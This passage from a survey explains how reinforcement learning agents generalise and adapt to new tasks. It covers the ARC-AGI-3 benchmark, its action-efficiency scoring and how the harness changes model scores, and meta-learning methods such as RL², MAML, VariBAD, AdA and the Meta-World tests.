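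From the first few million steps to about 50 million, joint training made the network better at learning new levels but not much better at playing them immediately. A researcher who used zero-shot performance to decide when to stop training would have stopped far too early for an agent that was going to keep learning.

The experiment does not show what the network gained in that period. It may have become better at recognising objects and controlling the character, but still needed practice to learn the layout of each new level. Nichol and colleagues say that mastering a *Sonic* level involves some memorisation. JERK, a script that only remembers button presses, did better than PPO from scratch, which is consistent with this. They also warn that an algorithm that memorises levels quickly might not be good at other tasks. The result comes from one algorithm and one series of games, so the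 two scores could diverge at quite a different point with other algorithms or games.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*Sonic* agents have a million steps to learn a level in a game they may already know. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test that allows much less practice and uses much less familiar games. Most systems on its leaderboard are large language models, which read a text version of the screen and reply with an action. Their weights stay fixed during the test, so they can adapt only by using a record of what has happened so far, which is called *memory-based adaptation*.

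Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, such as keys or flowers, that would reveal what something is for.

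Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so what a player learns in the first level can save actions in the fourth. Before accepting a game, the developers run random play for up to a million steps to check that it never completes any level after the introductory one. Random play therefore scores close to zero.

The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Of the private games, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 for an official competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different rules, so a developer cannot prepare a model simply by training it on the public set.

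The foundation recruited ten members of the public to try each game. It accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first exposure to it. The paper's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

### Scoring by actions

The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level l, h_l is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If there are two middle values, it is the larger one. If the AI system completes the level in a_l actions, its level score is

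S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)².

Levels that the system does not complete score zero. The game score E is a weighted average, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k,

E = min( (1 + ... + k) / (1 + ... + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + ... + n·S_n) / (1 + ... + n) ).

The first term prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. The paper gives the maximum level score as 115%, but squaring the cap of 1.15 gives about 132%.

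Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. A system that also uses 10 actions scores 100%, one that uses 20 scores 25%, and one that uses 50 scores 4%. Now suppose a system playing a five-level game matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, uses twice the baseline number of actions on level 3, and fails on level 4. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

RHAE counts every action, including those the player takes to find out what the keys do, so in the two-agent example it would include the early episodes. Internal reasoning does not count, however long it takes. RHAE therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, not how much computation it uses.

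The squared penalty discourages trying everything until something works. The top two entries in a preview competition in 2025, before the full benchmark existed, both took that approach. The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to train a convolutional network to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the game states it had visited and scored 6.71%.

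To limit costs, the foundation stops a system that uses more than five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper says this makes a negligible difference because such a slow solution would score less than 4% anyway. That is true of the level itself, but a player must complete the levels in order, so the cut-off penalises a slow start much more heavily than the scoring formula alone does. Suppose a system needs six times the human number of actions on level 2 of a five-level game and matches the human baseline on the other four levels. Without the cut-off, it would score 87%. With the cut-off, it gets credit only for level 1 and scores less than 7%.

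At the launch in March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on the private games used to test commercial systems. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. In a five-level game, completing only the introductory level at the human baseline earns 6.7%, so these models were failing even most of the easy levels or using far too many actions.

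### What the model could remember

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each observation, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines which parts of the earlier exchange the model can still see. This last function limits how much a system that adapts through memory can learn.

The foundation chose a simple harness without tools because it wanted to measure the model's general ability rather than the ingenuity of the people who had prepared it for these games. One early experiment supports this concern. With a specialised harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but stayed at 0% on another, where the harness's strategy didn't suit the game.

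Even small changes to a standard harness can affect a comparison over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to write down information for later turns. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models, because it estimated the cost at $40,000, so their scores come from slightly different conditions.

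By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. The low score for GPT-5.6 Sol puzzled its developers, who knew that it had completed long commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to two features of the harness:

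- **Discarded reasoning.** The model reasons privately before it replies. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn.
- **Truncated history.** When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. The model then lost the results of its early experiments as well.

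OpenAI retested the model on the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings.

OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% requires considerably better play than an average person's. The estimate is this low because the human baseline leaves out people who failed a level and the formula heavily penalises anyone slower than the median.

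ARC Prize responded that it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder reported continued disagreement over whether the official test had used an older type of interface that left OpenAI's model without features already available for Claude.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. With the *Standard* harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The *Provider Adapter* preserved the model's private reasoning between turns and compacted long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives scores on the private games for six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

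| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they came from different effort settings. The Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which had appeared in its own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

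Both harnesses used the same model weights, games and scoring formula, but they differed in how much of its experience the model could still use. An action counts the same under RHAE whether or not the model remembers what it learned from it. With the Standard harness, Astra could use several actions to discover a rule, fail to write the rule down clearly, and then need more actions to discover it again.

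A *Sonic* agent has no comparable problem because fine-tuning stores what it learns in the network's weights, and the benchmark never resets them in the middle of a level. If the testers had restored the original weights every few minutes, they would have measured something quite different, even with the same million-step budget. An adaptation budget therefore has to specify what the agent can retain as well as how much experience it can gather.

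ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things, and neither gives the one correct score. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and to score well a model must recognise which discoveries will be useful later. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. This is closer to how customers use the model, and arguably closer to the human test, since the human players kept their own memories throughout a game. But companies build different memory features, so comparing their models this way also means comparing those features.

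The Provider Adapter combines retained reasoning with compaction, and ARC Prize did not test the two separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The adapter still gave a large benefit with reasoning effort set to none, when the model should have little private reasoning to retain. This suggests that retained reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

The gap between the harnesses also measures more than rule learning, because Astra's notes included the planned moves it had not yet made, as well as where objects were and how they interacted. A player who knew every rule would still do worse after losing track of a half-finished plan.

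A model may also need few actions because its training included similar games, and RHAE does not distinguish this from fast adaptation. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that similar training helped models on its two earlier benchmarks, which use puzzles on coloured grids. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers with no mention of the benchmark's name or colours, yet its reasoning referred to the correct colour for each number. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably included many of these puzzles. It also warned that training on enough similar tasks can reduce or remove the need to adapt during the test. The differences between ARC-AGI-3's public and private games make this less likely but can't rule it out.

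With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. The finding means that the adaptation curve for a single game may look more like a step than a slope. Averaging over many games can hide this, because the steps occur at different times and combine into a smooth curve.

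A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run programs, so it could also store what it learned outside its memory. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

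### Scores up to December 2026

Several models have since reached or come close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. It gives one score per entry without stating the harness, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports separate scores for some models, which show that the list uses the higher one. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the Standard harness, so its 97.72% must come from the Provider Adapter.

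| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes both the scores and the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead with the Provider Adapter. All four models score above 97% with the Provider Adapter, so those scores are too close to distinguish the models well. The Standard scores differ widely, though part of the difference may reflect how well each model takes notes.

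Systems other than large commercial models can also score highly. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Less capable commercial models still score poorly. ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and a DeepSeek model from October at 5.81%.

ARC Prize says Astra has met the benchmark's original challenge, but notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals. An agent that works out a rule in one of these games can rely on it until the game ends. In a less predictable environment, it would also have to notice when something it had learned was no longer true.

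## How agents are trained to adapt, and how far their adaptation reaches

Nichol and colleagues trained PPO jointly on 47 *Sonic* levels. This made it better at learning new levels, but only as a side effect, because the training rewarded high scores on the levels being played rather than fast learning. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains agents specifically to learn fast. It gives an agent limited experience in each of many tasks and changes the agent so that it makes better use of such experience in the next one. Each *task* here is one environment with its own dynamics and reward, which are fixed by a context.

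### Two loops

Meta-reinforcement learning runs one learning process inside another:

1. Draw a context c from the training contexts.
2. In the *inner loop*, the agent plays K episodes in c and adapts as it goes.
3. In the *outer loop*, a training algorithm looks at how well the agent did and adjusts a set of parameters θ that all tasks share, so that the inner loop will work better.
4. Repeat with new contexts.

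After training, θ stays fixed and only the inner loop runs in the held-out environments. If R_k(c) is the expected return in episode k, the outer loop usually looks for the θ that maximises

E_c[ R_1(c) + R_2(c) + ... + R_K(c) ].

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, also describe a version in which the first k episodes don't count and only episode k + 1 does. The choice affects how an agent learns to explore. If every episode counts, the agent has to weigh the value of information against the reward it gives up. If the first k don't count, it can use all of them to gather information, however badly it scores.

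The main methods differ in whether the inner loop changes the network's memory, its weights, or an explicit estimate of the current task.

### A memory that lasts across episodes

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, put the whole inner loop into the memory of a recurrent network. Such a network keeps a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it updates at every time step. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the method works:

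1. At each step, the network receives the current observation together with its previous action and the reward that followed.
2. It combines this input with its hidden state, chooses an action and updates the hidden state.
3. When an episode ends, the environment restarts but the hidden state carries over.
4. After K episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network's weights. The hidden state is then cleared for the next task.

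RL² stands for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning. The slow part trains the network's weights over many tasks, and the fast part is the trained network adapting to a new task by updating its hidden state. RL² differs from an ordinary agent with a recurrent network mainly because it carries the hidden state across episodes.

Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind either a left or a right door, with equal probability, and stays there for four episodes. The agent can open one door per episode. On average, an agent without memory collects 2 points, while one that remembers what it found collects 3.5, because it has an even chance in the first episode and always succeeds afterwards. Training for total reward over the four episodes is enough to favour the rule "if the left door was empty, open the right one", so nobody has to program it.

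Hoppmann and Scholz report that RL² explored about as well as possible in simple bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. In simulated locomotion and robot manipulation, its performance rose a little at first and then levelled off.

### A starting point for gradient steps

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) presents MAML, which keeps ordinary gradient-based learning as the inner loop and trains only the initial weights. The goal is to find weights from which a few updates produce a good policy in any of the training tasks.

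Ada and Ugur (2024), in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write out the two updates for reinforcement learning. Let R_c(θ) be the expected return in task c of a policy with weights θ. With one inner step, the adapted weights are

θ_c = θ + α ∇R_c(θ),

where α is the step size and ∇R_c(θ) is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the return fastest. The agent estimates this direction from a batch of episodes. It then plays new episodes with θ_c, and the outer loop uses them to improve the starting weights:

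θ ← θ + β ∇_θ Σ_c R_c(θ_c).

The outer loop scores the policy after adaptation but changes the weights from before it. By the chain rule, each term of its gradient is

∇_θ R_c(θ_c) = [I + α ∇²R_c(θ)] ∇R_c(θ_c),

where I is the identity matrix. Finn and colleagues describe this as a gradient through a gradient. The second derivatives in the bracket are expensive and difficult to estimate from episodes, so a cheaper variant called first-order MAML leaves them out.

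The best starting point for adaptation can be a bad policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and faces two equally likely tasks. The return is −4θ² in the first and −(θ − 1)² in the second, so the best weights are 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.1, one exact gradient step moves the weight 80% of the way to its best value in the first task but only 20% of the way in the second.

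| Starting weight | Average return before adapting | Average return after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.208 |
| 0.8 | −1.30 | −0.064 |

Ordinary joint training would find a weight of 0.2, which is best for a policy that will never adapt, because mistakes in the first task are heavily penalised. MAML would find a weight of 0.8, which is best for a policy that will take one adaptation step, because the agent can correct those mistakes quickly.

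MAML depends on a single starting point that is within a few steps of good weights for every task, and such a point is less likely to exist as the tasks become more varied. MAML may also work differently than its designers intended. Hoppmann and Scholz cite evidence that the early layers of a MAML network barely change during adaptation, so the method may mainly learn features useful in all the tasks.

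### Inferring a hidden task variable

An agent can also treat adaptation as working out which task it is in. In VariBAD, which Hoppmann and Scholz describe in detail, a variable z stands for whatever distinguishes one task from another. The agent has three parts:

- An *encoder*, which is a recurrent network, reads the agent's experience in the task so far and produces a probability distribution over z. This distribution is the agent's belief about the task.
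- A *decoder* uses z to predict states and rewards. It is needed only in training, where it forces z to carry information about how the task works.
- The policy chooses an action from the current state and the belief, including how uncertain the belief is.

The training loss combines the usual reinforcement learning loss, the decoder's prediction error and a penalty for large changes in the belief. During a test, the weights stay fixed but the belief changes after every step.

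The encoder learns to approximate Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all floors are slippery, and a robot's foot slips on 80% of steps on a slippery floor and 20% of steps on a dry one. After one slip, the probability that the floor is slippery rises from 50% to 80%, and after two slips in a row it reaches 94%. A robot that uses this estimate can start to walk more carefully before it falls.

PEARL, an earlier method, also infers a hidden variable from recent experience. It can train on stored experience from older versions of the policy, so it needs less new experience for training. In the comparisons that Hoppmann and Scholz review, VariBAD adapted to simulated locomotion tasks within a single episode, while PEARL failed to solve some of them in its first two episodes. RL² adapted about as quickly as VariBAD, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the recurrent network both methods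 use.

### The generalisation gap of adaptation itself

Fine-tuning uses a general-purpose learning algorithm that people designed. A meta-trained agent learns how to adapt from a particular set of tasks, and its way of adapting can overfit to those tasks just as a policy can. In the example with the doors, the rule "if the left door was empty, open the right one" works in every training task. If a test puts the reward behind a third door, an agent with this rule may return to the right-hand door in every episode, whereas an agent that opened doors at random would eventually find the reward.

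A researcher can measure how far an agent's adaptation reaches by plotting one adaptation curve for the training tasks and another for the held-out tasks. The table shows average returns for a hypothetical agent.

| Episode | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| 4 | 90 | 25 | 65 |

The first-episode gap is the ordinary generalisation gap, and it is small. By the fourth episode it has grown to 65 points, because the agent improves by 70 points in the training tasks but by only 10 in the held-out ones. An evaluator who looked only at the first-episode scores and the training curve would miss the problem.

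Hoppmann and Scholz call this failure *meta-overfitting* and define a *meta-generalisation error* to measure it. For each task, they take the adapted learner's loss on fresh data minus its loss on the data it adapted to. They sum these differences over the held-out tasks and subtract the sum for the training tasks. They warn that the result is hard to interpret in reinforcement learning, because tasks can have rewards on quite different scales. The error also has the same weakness as the ordinary gap, since it would be zero for an agent that learns nothing on any task.

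Grigsby and colleagues measured how the gap depends on the training tasks. In their ColorGrid environment, an agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid looking for the square with the highest reward. It isn't told the reward of each square or how the labels that identify its location have been scrambled. The researchers separately varied the number of scramblings and the number of reward patterns in training, then gave each agent six episodes in new tasks. Increasing either number helped, but closing the gap required a diverse mixture of both.

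In one experiment, researchers trained agents on 10,000 versions of a simulated walker, with different bodies, joints, motors and ground friction, but always rewarded them for walking forwards. An ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent coped well with new bodies, but failed to follow the new reward when the researchers rewarded it for crouching or walking backwards instead. A likely reason is that the reward had never provided new information during training, so the agent had no reason to learn from it.

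### AdA and billions of training tasks

If training on too few kinds of task causes meta-overfitting, an obvious remedy is to train on many more. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) took this approach further than earlier work had by training their agent, AdA, in XLand 2.0, a generator of 3D worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

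In each task, the player sees the world in first person and receives a description of the goal, such as bringing two objects together. Rules determine how objects change when they touch. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the player has to discover them by experiment. Combining the wrong objects can make the goal impossible to reach until the world resets.

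AdA adapts in the same basic way as RL², but replaces the simple recurrent network with a transformer, which can look back at specific past moments. Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory through the last attempt. In training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, and an automatic curriculum picked tasks at the edge of its ability from a pool of 25 billion.

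The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, giving it between 1 and 13 attempts at each. They scored only the last attempt and compared that score with the score of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. The second attempt brought the largest gain, but the score kept rising up to the thirteenth. With a single attempt, AdA matched an agent trained only for single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempt worse.

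The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed single-player tasks. Both median scores rose with the number of attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. Their absolute scores are harder to compare, because the human players reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. XLand's generated tasks almost never include this situation, and even after training on billions of them, AdA could not adapt to it.

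Further experiments varied one ingredient at a time:

- **Memory.** A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in these tasks. Adding an attention mechanism to it recovered most of the transformer's performance.
- **Network size.** Larger networks helped more when the agent had many attempts than when it had one, so size improved adaptation more than zero-shot generalisation.
- **Number of tasks.** Agents trained on 200 million tasks did worse on held-out tasks than agents of the same size trained on 25 billion. The difference was greater for the larger network, which the team interprets as overfitting to the smaller pool.

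Few researchers could repeat AdA at the same scale. Grigsby and colleagues call it a rare exception in a field that still mostly studies toy problems, and note that its tasks took a team of developers and a commercial game engine to build. Hoppmann and Scholz still describe it as the state of the art in 2026, and identify two main directions of research since AdA. AMAGO made transformer agents easier to train on long histories and to apply to different kinds of observation. ECET and HTrMRL reduced the computation needed by processing each episode separately before relating episodes to one another.

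### New positions and new kinds of task in Meta-World

XLand's held-out tasks come from the same generator as its training tasks, but Meta-World lets researchers test agents on kinds of task that were not in training. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing a block, opening a drawer, closing a door and assembling parts. All the tasks share one format for observations and actions, and researchers report the percentage of attempts that succeed.

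| Test | Training | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | one kind of task, with many goal positions | the same kind of task, with new goal positions |
| ML10 | 10 kinds of task | 5 other kinds |
| ML45 | 45 kinds of task | 5 other kinds |

In ML1, an agent that has learned to push a block to many places has to push it to a new one. The goal's position is usually hidden, so the agent must find it from the rewards. Adapting to a new position is close to interpolating along an ordered factor. In ML10 and ML45, an agent may have to perform an action that no training task required. The kind of task is an unordered factor, and Kirk and colleagues expected a new kind to be the hardest case.

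In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) ran MAML and RL² on the larger tests, allowing ten adaptation episodes before scoring. Both had only modest success on the held-out tasks, and MAML did about equally well whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 kinds of task. Even 45 is a small sample of what a robot arm can do. McLean and colleagues argue that future benchmarks should fill the gap between ML1 and ML45 with a wider range of tasks.

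### Two versions of the same benchmark

McLean and colleagues also found that researchers had been comparing results from different versions of Meta-World. The benchmark's maintainers had replaced its reward functions without documenting the change. In a pick-and-place task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per time step on success, and the new one reaches 10.

The change affected published rankings. The table gives success rates for two algorithms on MT10, a related test in which agents train on ten tasks and are scored on the same ten.

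| Algorithm | Published comparison | Rerun, old rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published comparison, MOORE led Soft Modularization by 17 points. MOORE's score came from the new rewards, while Soft Modularization's score matches results from the old ones. The lead disappeared when McLean and colleagues ran both methods with the new rewards.

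Of the two meta-reinforcement learning methods, MAML performed about the same with either set of rewards, but RL² did much worse with the old set. This is probably because RL² takes each reward as an input to its network, and inputs in the hundreds or thousands make training difficult. With the new rewards, its results were statistically indistinguishable from MAML's. The weak RL² score in the original Meta-World paper may therefore reflect the scale of the rewards more than any limit on adaptation through memory. McLean and colleagues released a version of the benchmark that lets researchers select either set of rewards.

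### MetaBFM: familiar skills and unfamiliar tasks

In November 2026, Grigsby and colleagues tested a new method, MetaBFM, on both ML1 and ML45. It combines meta-reinforcement learning with a *behaviour foundation model*, which learns without rewards. Such a model learns a list of features f(s) for each state s, and assumes that the reward in any task is roughly a weighted sum of them:

reward ≈ f(s) · z.

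For every list of weights z, the model learns a policy that maximises the reward defined by those weights. In a new task, the agent estimates z from the rewards it receives and switches to the corresponding policy. Researchers call this "zero-shot reinforcement learning" because the network needs no further training, but it is still a form of adaptation because the agent must experience rewards in the new task.

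MetaBFM has two adjustable settings that let the same network explore, follow rewards as an ordinary meta-trained agent would, or infer z. It came close to perfect success on six ML1 tasks. On the 45 training tasks of ML45, it did about as well as supervised meta-reinforcement learning, the ordinary kind that has rewards throughout training. On the five held-out tasks, it failed both when following rewards and when inferring z. When it inferred z, its success rate stayed near zero however the researchers adjusted the inference.

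A further experiment helps explain the failure. The researchers replaced the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point, chosen near places the agent had reached while exploring. MetaBFM kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task it had in training when it inferred z, but succeeded at about the rate of chance when it followed rewards or explored. The agent could therefore pursue a new objective in the held-out environments as long as the necessary movements were familiar. This suggests that it failed the original held-out tasks because it lacked the necessary skills, which it could not gain by working out the reward.

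The Meta-World results come from a single training run, which began with recordings from several days of earlier meta-training. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain a score so close to zero, but it could explain smaller differences between MetaBFM and the supervised agent, so these mean little.

### METTA: success on held-out kinds of task

Najar, Hasani and colleagues reported a very different result in *METTA* in October 2026. Their agent succeeded in over 50% of attempts on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45, beating the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. It also beat them on new instances of the kinds of task it had trained on.

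METTA's memory is a small neural network. At every time step, a gradient step trains it to predict one transformed version of the agent's recent experience from another. The memory resets after each episode, but the agent keeps a short summary of every episode that it can consult later. The rest of the network stays fixed during the test.

The 50% can't be set against MetaBFM's near-zero score, because the tests differed in several ways.

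| | MetaBFM | METTA |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the goal in ML45 | hidden | visible |
| Simulated robot arm | Franka Panda | Sawyer |
| Episodes per task in training | 2 | 5 |
| Training runs | 1 | 5 |

The first difference, whether the agent can see the goal, is probably the most important. An agent that can see where an object has to go only needs to find out what to do with it. Najar and colleagues describe visible goals as the convention for ML10 and ML45, but McLean and colleagues say that Meta-World hides the goal in all its meta-reinforcement learning tests, and Grigsby and colleagues follow them. METTA's lead over its competitors is still meaningful, since Najar and colleagues showed all of them the goal.

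Visible goals also make it harder to tell how much of the 50% is due to adaptation. When the researchers switched off the memory's gradient steps, performance on ML10 hardly changed. In an ML1 pushing task with a hidden goal, the same change caused a large drop in performance in the first episode, and the agent had not caught up after 25 episodes. Without summaries of earlier episodes, however, success on ML10's held-out tasks stayed at around 30%. Some of METTA's success on ML10 therefore seems to come from experience in the new task, and the rest from skills that worked immediately.

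Another of their experiments isolates the generalisation gap of adaptation. Najar and colleagues replaced METTA's memory with three other designs and changed nothing else. All the versions learned the ML10 training tasks well, but two of the replacements, a standard recurrent network and a newer design named Mamba, did substantially worse than the original on the held-out tasks. Measuring adaptation only on the training tasks would have given no reason to prefer one memory over another.

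### Why published results are hard to compare

Hoppmann and Scholz complain that results in this field are generally hard to compare. Researchers use different benchmarks and different measures, and often don't define the measures. The early benchmarks were often too simple to require real adaptation. In many papers "performance" means only the score after adaptation, and readers have to work out the speed of adaptation from a graph.

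The survey proposes separate definitions for several of these measures. *Adaptation speed* is how quickly performance improves with each round of learning, and *sample efficiency* is how much it improves with each additional piece of experience. An agent that replays a single episode many times could adapt slowly but still be sample efficient.

Hoppmann and Scholz's own review shows why the missing definitions matter. In one locomotion test, a simulated cheetah must run at a target speed that it can learn only from its rewards. On tasks outside the training distribution, MAML scored no better than −400, while RL² scored about −150 almost from the first episode. They suspect that RL² did better because it adapts quickly and needs little experience, but they conclude that the published graphs are not enough to confirm this. A high score from the first episode could equally come from a policy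 that generalises well and hardly adapts.

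## When doing well at once requires learning within the episode

A policy can score well in its first episode on a new level because the behaviour it learned in training already works there, or because it learns what to do during the episode. A zero-shot score does not distinguish these two cases, so generalisation and adaptation are hardest to tell apart within a single episode.

### What one episode allows

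The zero-shot objective covers a single episode, but the policy can use its history from that episode. Kirk and colleagues therefore note that a policy can adapt during the test, for instance through a recurrent network, although they rule out further training at that stage. The agents described so far fall into four cases.

| Agent | What changes during the test | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
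| Memoryless policy | nothing | generalisation |
| Recurrent policy, one episode | its hidden state, until the episode ends | generalisation, possibly with adaptation inside it |
| Memory kept across episodes, as in RL² | its hidden state, over all the episodes | adaptation, from the second episode on |
| Weight updates, as in fine-tuning | the network itself | adaptation |

Recurrent policies are the difficult case, partly because the experimenter decides how long an episode lasts. Suppose a robot hand rotates a cube 50 times and keeps its memory throughout. The experimenter could call this one episode of 50 rotations or 50 episodes of one rotation each. The hand would behave identically, but its average performance would be a zero-shot score in the first case and an adaptation score in the second.

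Weight updates can also make it unclear whether an agent is still training. METTA's memory is a small network updated by gradient steps during an episode. An agent that erased such a memory after every episode would fit the survey's formula, which requires only a rule that turns histories into actions, but it would arguably break the ban on further training.

Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent for the one-episode case. A network called a context encoder uses the agent's experience in the current episode to summarise hidden properties of the environment, such as the length of a pendulum. The policy acts on this summary and the current observation, and the weights stay fixed during the test. At the first step the summary is all zeros, because the agent has no evidence yet.

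In training, they compared this agent with one that was told the hidden property and one that had no information about it. The table shows the area under each agent's learning curve, where higher is better.

| Task | Hidden property | No information | Told the property | Infers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | time between steps | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum | length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −78,892 |
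| MountainCar | engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 510,677 |

In Cartpole, knowing the property made almost no difference. In Pendulum, agents that inferred it did as well as agents that were told it. In MountainCar, where the engine can push backwards, inferring the property gave about half the benefit of being told it. These are training results, but they show that the value of learning within an episode depends on whether the hidden property changes what the agent should do.

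### Why a fully visible level can still be partly hidden

A pendulum's length is missing from the observation, so an agent has an obvious reason to work it out. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that an agent can have the same reason even when the screen shows the complete state. Their argument has five steps:

1. An agent trains on a finite number of levels. Many different environments are consistent with its experience there and differ only on other levels.
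2. On a new level, the agent should therefore be uncertain which of these environments it faces. If D is its training experience, P(M | D) is the probability that it faces environment M.
3. M stays the same throughout the episode and affects what the agent's actions achieve, but the agent cannot observe it. M is therefore a hidden part of the state.
4. A decision problem with a hidden state is a *partially observed* MDP, or POMDP. The policy's expected test return, given what the agent knows, is its return in this POMDP: E_M[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D). Here J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M.
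5. The best policy in a POMDP often depends on the history. If the policy has no memory, the best it can do may be to choose some actions at random.

Ghosh and colleagues call the result the *epistemic POMDP* because the agent's lack of knowledge, rather than a gap in its observations, hides the state. The best policy for unseen levels may need memory or randomness, even though a deterministic, memoryless policy would be optimal in every training level.

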